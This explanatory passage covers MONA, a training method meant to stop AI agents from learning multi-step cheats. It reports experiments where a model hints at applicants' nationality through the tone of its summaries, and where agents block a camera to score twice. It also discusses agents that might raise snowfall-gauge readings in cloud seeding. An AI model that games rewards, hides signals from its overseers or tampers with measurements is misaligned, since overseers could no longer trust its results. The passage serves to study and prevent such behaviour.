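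The protection depends on not basing approval on outcomes. In another experiment, a model had to summarize loan applications without the applicants' nationality before deciding whether to accept them. By design, nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision. When the researchers based approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from the summaries, the model learned to hint at nationality through their tone.

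MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as writing a program that just lists the answers the tests expect. It can also keep an agent from learning a good strategy that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and intended it for much more capable ones.

Approval from people is expensive, so developers would probably train a model to provide it. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested this in a simple game where an agent can block a camera to score twice. In the original study, agents given ordinary training cheated in 91.5% of games. Agents trained using MONA with perfect approval never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. With Heath's best learned approval model, the agent never cheated but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. That agent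 trained for about 1,500 steps, compared with about a million in the original study, so the low figure may be mostly due to too little training.

In cloud seeding, the main weakness of rewarding an agent for an overseer's approval is that the overseer may be wrong about what works. In 1970, a meteorologist who trusted the Climax results would have approved flights into warm-topped clouds that later measurements showed already had plenty of ice. An agent trained on that approval would have learned to seed the wrong clouds. An outcome-based reward could eventually reveal the mistake, but it doesn't distinguish an agent that made more snow from one that found a way to raise the snowfall readings.

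A developer can use approval to train the agent and a randomised trial to test it. The developer does not update the agent during the trial, and the trial's result determines how much the water agency pays. If the trial finds no benefit in one type of storm, the meteorologist can stop approving flights into it. Approval scores should not depend on the results of individual flights, or the agent will again have a reason to influence the readings.

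This separation fails if the developer trains 100 agents on approval and then sells the one with the best results over a winter. Choosing by outcome is also optimisation, and it favours agents that were lucky or that happened to affect the gauges. The developer can still choose that way, but the agency should base payment only on storms after the choice.
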